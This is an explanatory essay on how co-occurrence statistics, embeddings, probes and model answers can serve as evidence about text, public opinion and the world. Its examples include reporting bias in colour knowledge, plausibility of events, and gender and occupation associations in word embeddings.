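# What language model associations can tell us about the world

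## What a model's associations are and what they might be evidence of

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words by training on a very large body of text. In training, it forms associations between names, ideas and groups, such as a senator with a set of policies, a town with a province, or an occupation with one gender more than the other. An association is any link the model makes between two items, whether researchers find it in the model's answers or in the numbers it computes to produce them. Researchers use associations as evidence, sometimes about the language itself and sometimes about the people and places the language describes.

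Suppose a researcher asks a language model to rate how close two political movements are from 0 to 10, and gets an 8. The movements may share members and money. But the rating could also be 8 because journalists often name them in the same articles when they fight in the same streets, or because much of the public believes in an alliance that never existed and writes about it on internet forums. To judge between these explanations, the researcher needs to know how the text a model is trained on affects its rating, and what besides actual closeness could raise it.

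### From words on a page to numbers

A model's associations are built from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other compared with chance. "Near" means within a window of a chosen size, such as four words on either side. In the 1950s, linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, and most later methods rely on that observation.

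Raw counts mislead, because common words turn up next to everything. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, for which researchers often cite Church and Hanks (1990), *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*:

PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i × P_j) )

P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word occurring, and P_ij is the probability of both occurring in the same window. If the words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j, so the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

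If movement A appears in 2,000 of a million news passages and movement B in 1,000, chance alone would put them together in about 2 passages. If they actually appear together in 200, the ratio is 100, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 4.6. The word "government" appears in 50,000 passages, 300 of them with movement A. That is more than B shares with A, but chance alone would give 100, so the ratio is 3 and the PMI is only 1.1.

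PMI doesn't depend on what the passages are about, so two hundred reports of joint marches and two hundred reports of street fights both give 4.6. It is also unstable for rare names. If A appeared in two passages and B in only one of those, the PMI would be 13.1, based on a single passage.

A word embedding is a list of numbers standing for a word, learned from co-occurrence. In the simplest kind the numbers are the counts themselves. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give these counts from Wikipedia:

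| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Cosine similarity is the standard way to compare two such lists. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). The division keeps frequent words, which have large counts everywhere, from scoring as similar to every other word. For lists of counts, the result ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

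Embeddings in practical use are shorter, with 50 to 1,000 numbers per word, and a program learns them. Word2vec, released in 2013, starts from random lists and works through a text, shifting each word's list towards those of its neighbours and away from those of randomly drawn words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that this procedure comes close to compressing a large table of co-occurrence scores. The score for each pair of words is

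M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

It is close to PMI when the ratio is near 1, but it cannot exceed 2. Movement A and "government" would score 1.0, and the two movements would score 1.96. Short lists cannot reproduce every entry of such a table, so they keep the broad patterns that involve many words.

Two words can therefore have similar embeddings without ever appearing near each other. Karkada and colleagues built the co-occurrence table for English Wikipedia (2.72 billion words), then set every entry that paired one month with another to the level expected by chance. Embeddings of 1,000 numbers still arranged the months in a circle, in calendar order. The order could be recovered from the rest of the vocabulary because many words, such as "skiing", "beaches" and "hurricanes", are associated with a season. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore it. Jurafsky and Martin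 call this kind of indirect link second-order co-occurrence. "Wrote" and "book" have a first-order link because they appear near each other, while "wrote" and "said" have a second-order link because they have similar neighbours. Two movements with similar neighbours may share a decade, a country or a style of protest and have had no contact. A third factor that produces an association without the relation it is taken to show is called a confound, and confounds are common in co-occurrence data.

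Word2vec embeddings are static, meaning that a word has the same numbers in every context. Because "May" the month and "may" the verb share the same numbers, Karkada and colleagues had to leave the word out when they computed the circle. Large language models compute new numbers, called hidden states, for each word in each context. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and produces 2,304 numbers for every word or word fragment after each layer. Karkada and colleagues gave it the phrase "The month of the year is" followed by the name of a month, and took the numbers at the last position. The months again formed a circle, this time with May between April and June.

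### Asking, measuring and probing

The simplest way to read an association is to ask the model, as with the rating of 8. This requires no access to the model's internals, and a researcher can ask about anything that fits in a sentence. But the answer can depend on things other than the relation in question. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested whether three families of models could tell if one statement follows from another. The models relied on whether they had memorised the second statement as true, and on a crude rule about which words are more frequent in text. They appeared competent when these shortcuts gave the right answer.

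A researcher can skip the question and measure the distance between two vectors, usually by cosine. This removes the effect of wording, but the result still depends on other choices, such as how many surrounding words are used in training. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels. With a window of two words on each side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools. With a window of five, they were Dumbledore and Malfoy. So a narrow window would tend to bring out movements of the same type, and a wide one whatever belongs to the same story, including opponents. Results also vary from run to run because word2vec starts from random numbers, and a few documents can shift a vector noticeably. Jurafsky and Martin recommend training several sets of embeddings on resampled documents and averaging them.

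The third method is a probe, a simple and usually linear model that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from hidden states or embeddings. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state or embedding by a weight and adds up the results, and fitting it means finding the weights. Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia embeddings for the years from 1900 on, fitted a probe on 60 of them to predict the year as a number, and tested it on 60 others, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. The probe worked, and they could derive why. Years close together in time co-occur more often, and the embeddings inherit that ordering. A probe recovers information that nobody would get by asking a model. But the researcher has supplied the labels, and good predictions alone cannot show that the model represents the world and not just which words go together, as *World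 Properties without World Models* (2026) argues.

It would help to be able to recover the counts behind an association from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tried to do this by probing models' internals. The probes could often estimate how frequently a single word occurs in the training text to within a factor of ten, but their estimates of how frequently two words occur together barely beat the baseline. The count that would matter most for the two movements, how often they are mentioned together, is therefore the hardest to recover, and a researcher without the training text may have no way to check it.

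### Text, opinion and the world

An association may be evidence for a claim about text (how people write), about opinion (what people think), or about the world (how things are). Researchers easily move from one kind of claim to another, partly because the three so often agree. In Karkada and colleagues' example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". People also think of skiing as a winter activity, and in the northern hemisphere they do ski in winter. Treating the association as a fact about when there is snow would therefore be right in the northern hemisphere, but not in Chile and Australia, where the ski season includes August.

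Causes of death are an example of how a model's associations could match its training text but not the world. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from fifteen causes in the United States in 2023 with mentions of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together made up more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the articles was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was above 18,000. A model that learned perfectly from these outlets alone would link death with murder far more tightly than with heart disease. That link would be correct as a claim about news text but badly wrong as a claim about mortality, because of what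 linguists call reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about something and how often it is the case.

Public opinion doesn't exactly match either events or news coverage. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans believed that there was more crime than the year before, though crime fell a great deal over the period. Their beliefs seem closer to the news coverage than to the crime rate. Our World in Data also cites a survey in which 33% of those who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The survey doesn't show whether the news causes the worry or worried people seek out the news. This may not matter much for interpreting a model, since either way what people read is evidence of what they think. *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) adapted a language model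 to a week of coronavirus news from particular outlets and used it to predict how those outlets' audiences would answer surveys.

An association that is worthless as evidence about deaths can be decent evidence about fears. Its value always depends on the claim being tested and the alternative that claim is compared with.

### How far an association should move a belief

There is a standard way to make that question precise. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if a rival is true. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. If one treats degrees of belief as probabilities, which is the starting point of what philosophers call Bayesian epistemology (*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies it to language models), the rule for changing one's mind is short:

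odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model whether two groups are close. Beforehand, the researcher puts the probability that they cooperate at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The alternative is that writers merely discuss them together. The model answers "close" for 90% of pairs that cooperate and for 60% of pairs that only appear in the same articles. If it answers "close" for these two groups, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 4 and the probability to about 27%.

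Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs cooperate and 800 do not, and that the model labels 180 of the first group and 480 of the second as close. Only 180 of the 660 pairs labeled close, or about 27%, actually cooperate. If the model instead labeled 9% of the non-cooperating pairs as close, rather than 60%, there would be only 72 of these false positives. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and a label of "close" would raise the probability of cooperation from 20% to about 71%. The model identifies 90% of the cooperating pairs in both cases. The difference is how often it mislabels non-cooperating pairs because of shared coverage, and reports of a model's successes tend to omit this rate.

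The weaker model is still useful for ruling out cooperation. Only 20 of the 340 pairs it labels "not close" cooperate, so that label lowers the probability of cooperation from 20% to about 6%. Even when the presence of an association is weak evidence for a relation, its absence may be fair evidence against one.

Asking several models adds little evidence if they tend to make the same errors. If five models each returned "close" and their errors were independent, the researcher could raise the likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the fifth power, giving 7.6 and a probability of about 65%. But five models trained on much the same web pages will mostly make the same errors, because those errors come from the same articles. If the models always erred together, the second to fifth answers would add nothing and the probability would stay at 27%. The actual probability lies between these two figures, depending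 on how much training text the models share.

Estimating the 90% and the 60% also requires pairs of groups whose cooperation is known from records independent of the model, such as joint candidate lists or court files. For many interesting questions, nobody has compiled such records, so the researcher is guessing the likelihood ratio, explicitly or not.

### Why the world should show through the text

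One general reason to expect likelihood ratios above 1 is that what happens in the world affects what people write. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument. It treats images and texts as two projections of one underlying reality. A model that predicts either of them well has to capture something of what generates it, and the more data and tasks a model must handle, the fewer ways there are to do well on all of them. Image models and text models should therefore move towards the same picture of the world.

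The Platonic Representation Hypothesis compared vision models and language models using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each item, a vision model's nearest neighbours were found from the image alone and a language model's from the caption alone, and the test counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. Habits of writing alone can't easily explain this agreement, because vision models of this kind haven't learned from newspapers. But photographers also choose what to record, so the two sources may share some distortions.

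Later work has weakened this result but not overturned it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that text and image models agree about coarse structure almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but agree less about the fine ordering within a class. Longer captions helped only up to a point. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) examines a technical challenge by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and concludes that part of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, which larger models leave more room for. However, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, meaning that one model's space approximately matches the other's when rotated as a rigid whole. The finding about coarse and fine structure matters most for the two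 movements. It is no surprise that a model can tell a political party from a football club, but judging which of twenty parties are nearest to each other depends on order within a class, where this research offers the weakest support.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model represents the world or only text. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that a language model directly models a body of text, and that language is a self-contained universe of texts, not a map of the physical world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) instead treats language as a sensor that provides partial evidence of events, intentions and beliefs. Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) sorts the debate into five positions and defends a sixth, that models do refer to the world, partly through the structure of their internal representations and partly through their place in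 a chain of human communication. Using associations as evidence doesn't depend on resolving this dispute. Tree rings don't refer to anything, but they are good evidence of rainfall because rain makes trees grow. Associations can likewise be evidence if the world affected the text, the text affected the model, and not too much else interfered along the way.

Many things can distort the link between the world and a model's associations. Writers choose what to cover, as the coverage of deaths shows, and their choices affect even associations that look purely factual. In the Wikipedia embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, the years form a curve with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles deal with the wars. Selection can also hide a relation. Movements that cooperate in secret leave little text about it, which lowers the 90% in the worked example. A lively press raises the 60%,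 which also weakens the evidence.

Much knowledge is never written down, and *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025) points out that English and Chinese dominate written text. A model learns about a movement whose members write little, or write in a small language, mainly from what outsiders and opponents have written about it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) adds that models which reproduce the statistics of text tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. Models can also mislearn facts that the text states correctly. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models taught new facts were prone to learn which words occurred together without learning the fact that connected them. The experiment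 only covered facts added to an already trained model, so it may overstate the problem for things that appear in thousands of different training sentences.

After a model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further, and this post-training can change the model's answers without any change in the text. Farrell and colleagues describe tens of thousands of workers who rate model outputs for this purpose. If raters reward caution about politics, a model may return a 5 for every pair of movements. A 5 is then equally probable whether or not the movements cooperate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer is evidence only of the ratings. Word2vec embeddings and the hidden states of a model before post-training do not have this problem, which is one reason to measure distances or fit a probe even when asking the model would be easier.

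Finally, a model's rating depends on how the question is worded. Jurafsky and Martin separate similarity from relatedness, since coffee is not similar to a cup but the two are related. "Close" covers both, and a movement and its sworn enemy are related in this way. A court file or a poster could contradict an answer to "Do these groups hold joint events?" but not an answer to "How close are they?" *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) notes that a model's behaviour reflects the design of the prompt as well as the training data. Putting the evidence into the prompt does not fully solve the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a pairing that is frequent in the training text can override one that the prompt supports, so a model that has just processed a report of two movements' split may still rate them as allies.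 A simple check is to ask in several wordings, and with the two names in either order. If the rating moves by three points when only the wording has changed, a two-point difference between the ratings of two pairs of movements means very little.

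## The usual colours of things

Colour is the simplest case in which text and the world differ, because nearly everyone knows what colour a banana usually is and hardly anyone writes it down. In the books that Google has digitised, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". The philosopher Paul Grice offered a reason in 1975 with his maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A shopper who asks for a banana expects a yellow one, so speakers need to mention the colour only when it is different.

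Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the resulting gap its name, reporting bias, and added a second cause: people write about what interests them. In roughly a trillion words of web text from about 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Americans had 4.3 million car crashes that year and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentions car crashes 1.7 million times and plane crashes 604,000 times, which works out at 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,000 per plane crash. (The text isn't limited to one year or country, so the ratios are rough.)

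Programs of the time collected general knowledge by extracting statements from text and treating the frequent ones as more reliable. Gordon and Van Durme recall an evaluation of 480 such statements. People found statements more acceptable if they had been extracted more than once, but further repetition made almost no difference.

### Counting colours in text

To measure the bias, a researcher needs the colours of things from a source other than text. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often an object comes in each of the eleven basic colours of English. Every batch of objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected any batch of ratings in which spinach came out half green or less. They averaged the ratings for 521 objects and rescaled them into shares, so that a carrot came out as 80% orange.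 The workers rated from memory, so these shares reflect opinion, but opinion about the colour of carrots hardly differs from the truth.

The objects fell into three groups: 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with two to four, such as apples, and 115 that can be any colour, such as cars. Paik and colleagues counted how often a colour word came just before each object's name in Google Books. This happened in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, 9.7% for those with two to four, and 20.3% for those that can be any colour. People name the colour least often when it is easiest to guess, as Grice's maxim predicts.

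For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour in the books matched the raters' first choice 43.9% of the time. Random guessing among eleven colours would be right 9% of the time. The researchers also tested 14 language models with sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The best models from three families (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) got between 34% and 43% right, so none did better than the book counts. Their colour rankings were closer to the book counts than to the human ratings, with average correlations of 0.63 and 0.40 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

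Objects with one colour and objects with several differ less clearly in the errors than in the counts. Paik and colleagues concluded that models struggle most with single-colour objects, but the correlation with human ratings was 0.40 for that group, 0.42 for objects with several colours and 0.43 for objects of any colour, and it varied widely within each group. The gap was larger on a measure of how far apart two sets of shares are. However, a model that spreads its guesses evenly scores well on that measure for objects with several colours, such as cars, because their true shares are also fairly even.

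### What larger models did

Paik and colleagues thought that text-only training was inherently limited in this respect, because reporting bias is part of how people communicate. But their models were small, mostly with a few hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. They gave every prompt the same form, "It is known that most bananas have the color", and recorded the probability of each of the eleven colours as the next word. The table gives their results for objects with one typical colour, with five solved examples in the prompt. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates.

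| Model | Parameters | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 19.7% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
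| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The most frequent colour for an object in the books is its usual colour less than half the time. The largest GPT-3 model is wrong about one time in six. Even that may overstate the errors, since Liu and colleagues checked ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others came from ambiguous objects or from the way the dataset was built.

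The last two columns matter more for interpreting associations. As the GPT-3 models grew, their agreement with the book counts rose at first, and then their agreement with people overtook it. A somewhat larger model can therefore reproduce the bias more faithfully, and only a much larger one avoids it.

The prompt still mattered a great deal. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM model fell from 80.8% to 53.0%, and Davinci from 82.3% to 71.2%. The examples were about other objects, so they can't have taught PaLM the colour of a carrot. Presumably they made it clear what sort of answer was wanted. A poor result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

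These results are four years old, and the models are far behind those of 2026. They show only that a raw co-occurrence count can mislead where a larger model trained on similar text does not. Liu and colleagues took their counts from Google Books rather than the models' own training text, so the two texts were not the same.

### How a model can learn what people rarely write

Part of the answer is that the count was crude. It included a colour word only when the word came just before the object's name, so it missed "lemon yellow", where the object comes first, and "bananas turn yellow as they ripen", which states the general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may remember longer passages like the one about bananas better, and may also have learned what "most" means. Writers seldom put "most bananas" next to "green", so a model that takes "most" into account has a reason to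 prefer yellow. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Text also conveys much that its writers didn't set out to say. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme listed several ways this happens. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals what the speaker expected. A mention of a blue pencil suggests that pencils are not always blue. By the same reasoning, "the bananas were still green" is evidence that bananas end up some other colour. The phrase would mislead a count of colour words, but it can help a model that has learned why people write it to infer the usual colour.

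A model can also combine what it has learned about other things. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on images and captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, they point out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other.

A model can learn a thing's typical colour by these routes more easily than it can learn how common each colour is. In the web text that Gordon and Van Durme used, "brown hair" occurs 595,000 times and "red hair" 383,000 times. If these counts matched the proportions of people, 39% of those with brown or red hair would have red hair. A remark that red hair is rare would indicate that this figure is too high, but it wouldn't supply the right one.

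### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Events are harder to test than colours because there is no short list of answers. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. A sentence's probability is calculated from the probability of each word in its context, and a model passes if it gives the more plausible sentence the higher probability.

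In one set of pairs, the swapped version was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models chose correctly 96% of the time on average, and people always did. In another set, the swapped version was merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring a nanny. The models averaged 78% on these pairs and people 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, though even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%. The models also did better than a baseline that used only the PMI between each verb and its subject and object, which scored 66% on the impossible events and no better than chance on the unlikely ones.

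Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation of the gap. Writers mention unlikely events disproportionately often, so the training text contains too many of them, while impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, hardly ever appear. They did not count such events in the training text, so this remains a conjecture. They also discuss a second explanation, that "buy" needs a living buyer. A model can learn that rule from every sentence about buying, but no similar rule determines who tutors whom.

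Three years later, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that the result for impossible events breaks down easily. They gave a range of models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, pairs in which the impossible sentence fitted the topic and the possible one did not. In one pair, a car received a parking ticket from either "the brake" or "the explorer". Every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time. In a separate family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training lifted performance above chance. Word frequency also affected the scores, a problem that returns with names in the next section. The test covers only one kind of impossibility, lifeless things acting as if alive, but it isolates the cause well. The association between "brake" and "car" outweighed the fact that brakes can't write tickets.

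The models may nevertheless have represented the difference. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in hidden states, using sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how people separate the improbable from the impossible. For pairs of sentences such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire, they subtracted the hidden state for the second from that for the first, then averaged the differences over many pairs. The average is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new sentence's position along it indicates how possible the event is. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this measure separated the categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did, including on pairs built to mislead by topic.

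Lepori and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people would call an event possible. For "clean a cloud", which 5% of people called possible, it predicted 9% from hidden states and 57% from sentence probability. For "clean a road", which 97% called possible, the predictions were 94% and 62%. A sentence's probability depends on word frequency, length and topic as well as plausibility, so someone who reads it as a measure of what can happen may wrongly conclude that the language model lacks this knowledge.

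### Models trained on images

Pictures are an obvious way to learn the colours that text leaves out. In 2021, Paik and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to captions. Since CLIP doesn't fill in blanks, they trained a small probe on human colour ratings of 311 objects and tested it on others. The correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and about 0.55 for the best text-only models.

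Developers usually build more recent models by taking a finished language model and training it further on images, and it is much less certain that this helps with questions that have no picture. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral, with the text-only models they were built from on counting rectangles and trapeziums. The image-trained models did well when they could see the drawing, but did no better than the text-only models when given only the coordinates of the lines. Extra training that pushed the hidden states for the text towards those for the picture did help, so the limit lay in how developers had combined the two kinds of training. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) found that image-trained models were often better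 at text questions about which categories things belong to, although their underlying knowledge was much the same. Neither study tested colour, so they only give a reason to doubt that image training improves these models' colour associations.

Colour tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly assume that models already know the usual colours of things, and are designed to study other questions. For *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), the researchers asked a model for an object's likely colours and then recoloured the object in an unlikely one, producing pictures such as blue strawberries. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses these pictures to study how models switch between the colour they see and the colour they remember, and keeps only the cases in which the model gets both right. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) varies how much of a line drawing is coloured in, to find the point at which a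 model calls the object red. The assumption that models know the usual colours fits the trend Liu and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence than a fresh comparison with human ratings would be.

Captions also have reporting biases, and a model can't get around some of them by the indirect routes that work for colour. Kamath and colleagues studied what people omit when they describe a picture: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after. They estimate that only 0.1% of the roughly two billion captions in LAION describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Learning from one case also doesn't carry over to the next, because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Across 32 versions of CLIP, more data and larger models brought no improvement on spatial relations or on before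 and after.

Some commercial models of 2024 did far better. OpenAI's o1 scored at least 97% on both, though 65% on negation. The developers haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from size or from deliberately collected descriptions. Kamath and colleagues showed that people can supply the missing information by having workers caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the standard instructions, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

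## Gender, race and occupation in word embeddings

A model's associations between gender and occupations can be right about how many women do a job and about how strongly people think of it as a woman's job. Researchers can check the associations against a census for the first and a survey for the second. The first results, around 2017, suggested that static word embeddings could be used to measure society. Later work found that some of the association scores reflected little more than how often people's names appeared in the text.

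### The association test

Most of this work uses a test modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology, in which people pair categories of words as fast as they can. They pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones faster than the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaces speed with cosine similarity.

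Their word embedding association test, or WEAT, needs four lists of words: two sets of targets, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size, d, then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

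Suppose X is "engineer" and "carpenter", Y is "librarian" and "nurse", A is "he" and "man", and B is "she" and "woman". The cosines in this example are invented.

| Word | Average cosine with "he" and "man" | Average cosine with "she" and "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| carpenter | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| librarian | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| nurse | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.16 |

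The average of s is 0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.11, so d is 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. To see whether chance could produce this difference, the researcher splits the four words into two pairs in every possible way. Of the six splits, only the original gives a difference this large. A random split would match it one time in six, which is far too often to rule out chance, so real tests use longer lists. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits.

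Dividing by the standard deviation makes d a measure of how cleanly the two sets separate rather than how far apart they are. If every s in the table were a hundredth of its size, d would still be 1.8. A small influence of any kind can therefore produce a large d if it acts on all the words in one set and not on the other.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the WEAT to embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text and reproduced every IAT finding they tried. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50, compared with 1.35 for people). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41, compared with 1.17), and male names were closer to career words than female names were (1.81, compared with 0.72). They warn that the effect sizes for embeddings and people are not on the same scale, because the WEAT's "subjects" are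 words rather than people.

Some of the African American names from the psychology study were too rare in the web text to use. An earlier draft, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, lists 50 names for each group, but the test used only 32. European American names were also dropped at random to keep the groups the same size. So the two groups of names differed in frequency as well as ethnicity.

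### Jobs, stereotypes or both

Caliskan and colleagues also scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in each occupation in 2015. Similar scores for first names that both men and women use correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

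The 0.90 correlation shows that the make-up of the workforce is strongly reflected in text. But people's beliefs about jobs roughly follow the workforce, so the embedding could have picked up either. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. In embeddings trained on Google News, they measured whether each occupation was closer to words for women or to words for men. This accounted for 50% of the variation in women's share of occupations, a correlation of about 0.71. Online workers had also rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. For occupations with both ratings and census figures, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding measure, and the census figures for 45%.

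For each occupation, Garg and colleagues then calculated how far the embedding and the ratings each departed from what the occupation's share of women would predict. The two sets of departures had a correlation of 0.81. When raters thought of an occupation as more feminine than its workforce, the embedding usually placed it nearer to words for women than its workforce would predict, too. The embedding therefore reflected both who held the jobs and how people stereotyped them. Because its errors about jobs were mostly the ones people make, it is better evidence about opinions of occupations than about their actual workforces.

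The same paper extended the method back to 1910, with a separate embedding for each decade. The scores were related to census figures in every decade, though in the weakest they explained only 12% of the variation. A single formula for converting scores into percentages explained 24% of the variation across all decades, almost as much as a formula adjusted for each decade (30%). A given score therefore meant roughly the same thing in 1920 as in 1980. This makes the scores useful for tracking averages, but the single formula leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained, so it is of little use for estimating the figure for any one occupation.

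The average score also moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as the workforce did. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that rise over the same four decades will resemble each other, and Garg and colleagues used the census figures to put the two on a common scale. A harder test used surveys from 1933 and 1969 that asked Princeton students which traits they thought typical of Chinese people. Changes in the survey answers accounted for 47% of the variation in the changes in the embedding, though the comparison covered fifteen traits at most.

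The method did worse at predicting which occupations ethnic groups work in. Garg and colleagues represented each group by its common surnames, and the embedding accounted for 28% of the variation in Hispanic workers' share of occupations and 6.5% for Asian workers. They couldn't study Black Americans because Black and white Americans share too many surnames. Researchers comparing those two groups therefore tend to use first names.

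Sociologists still work this way. *The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work* (Jiang, 2025) tracks the prestige and gender typing of American occupations in text from 1900 to 2019. Others have moved to the hidden states of large language models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) used nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find a direction for gender in four models, then measured where 470 first names fell along it. A name's position correlated with the percentage of women among Americans with that name, but it shifted when the text mentioned a typically male or female occupation. The position also showed only to a limited extent which occupations the models predicted from a biography containing the name. An association can therefore be accurate about the world without being much help in predicting how the model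 will behave.

### Why gender matched the surveys and race did not

Occupation and gender could be an unusually easy case, so Joseph and Morgan (2020) tried seventeen dimensions in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* They asked 247 online workers about 57 kinds of people, such as doctors, thugs, mothers and senators. The questions covered age and gender, what percentage belong to each of five ethnic or racial groups, how good, powerful and active such people are, and how strongly they bring to mind seven institutions, such as the family or politics.

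They compared the average answers and three older surveys with twelve sets of public embeddings. For each set they tried several lists of words to define a dimension and several ways to compute a position on it. The average correlation over all combinations was 0.32. The choice of method mattered less than the choice of dimension. Associations with institutions and gender matched the surveys well, but associations with race matched them poorly.

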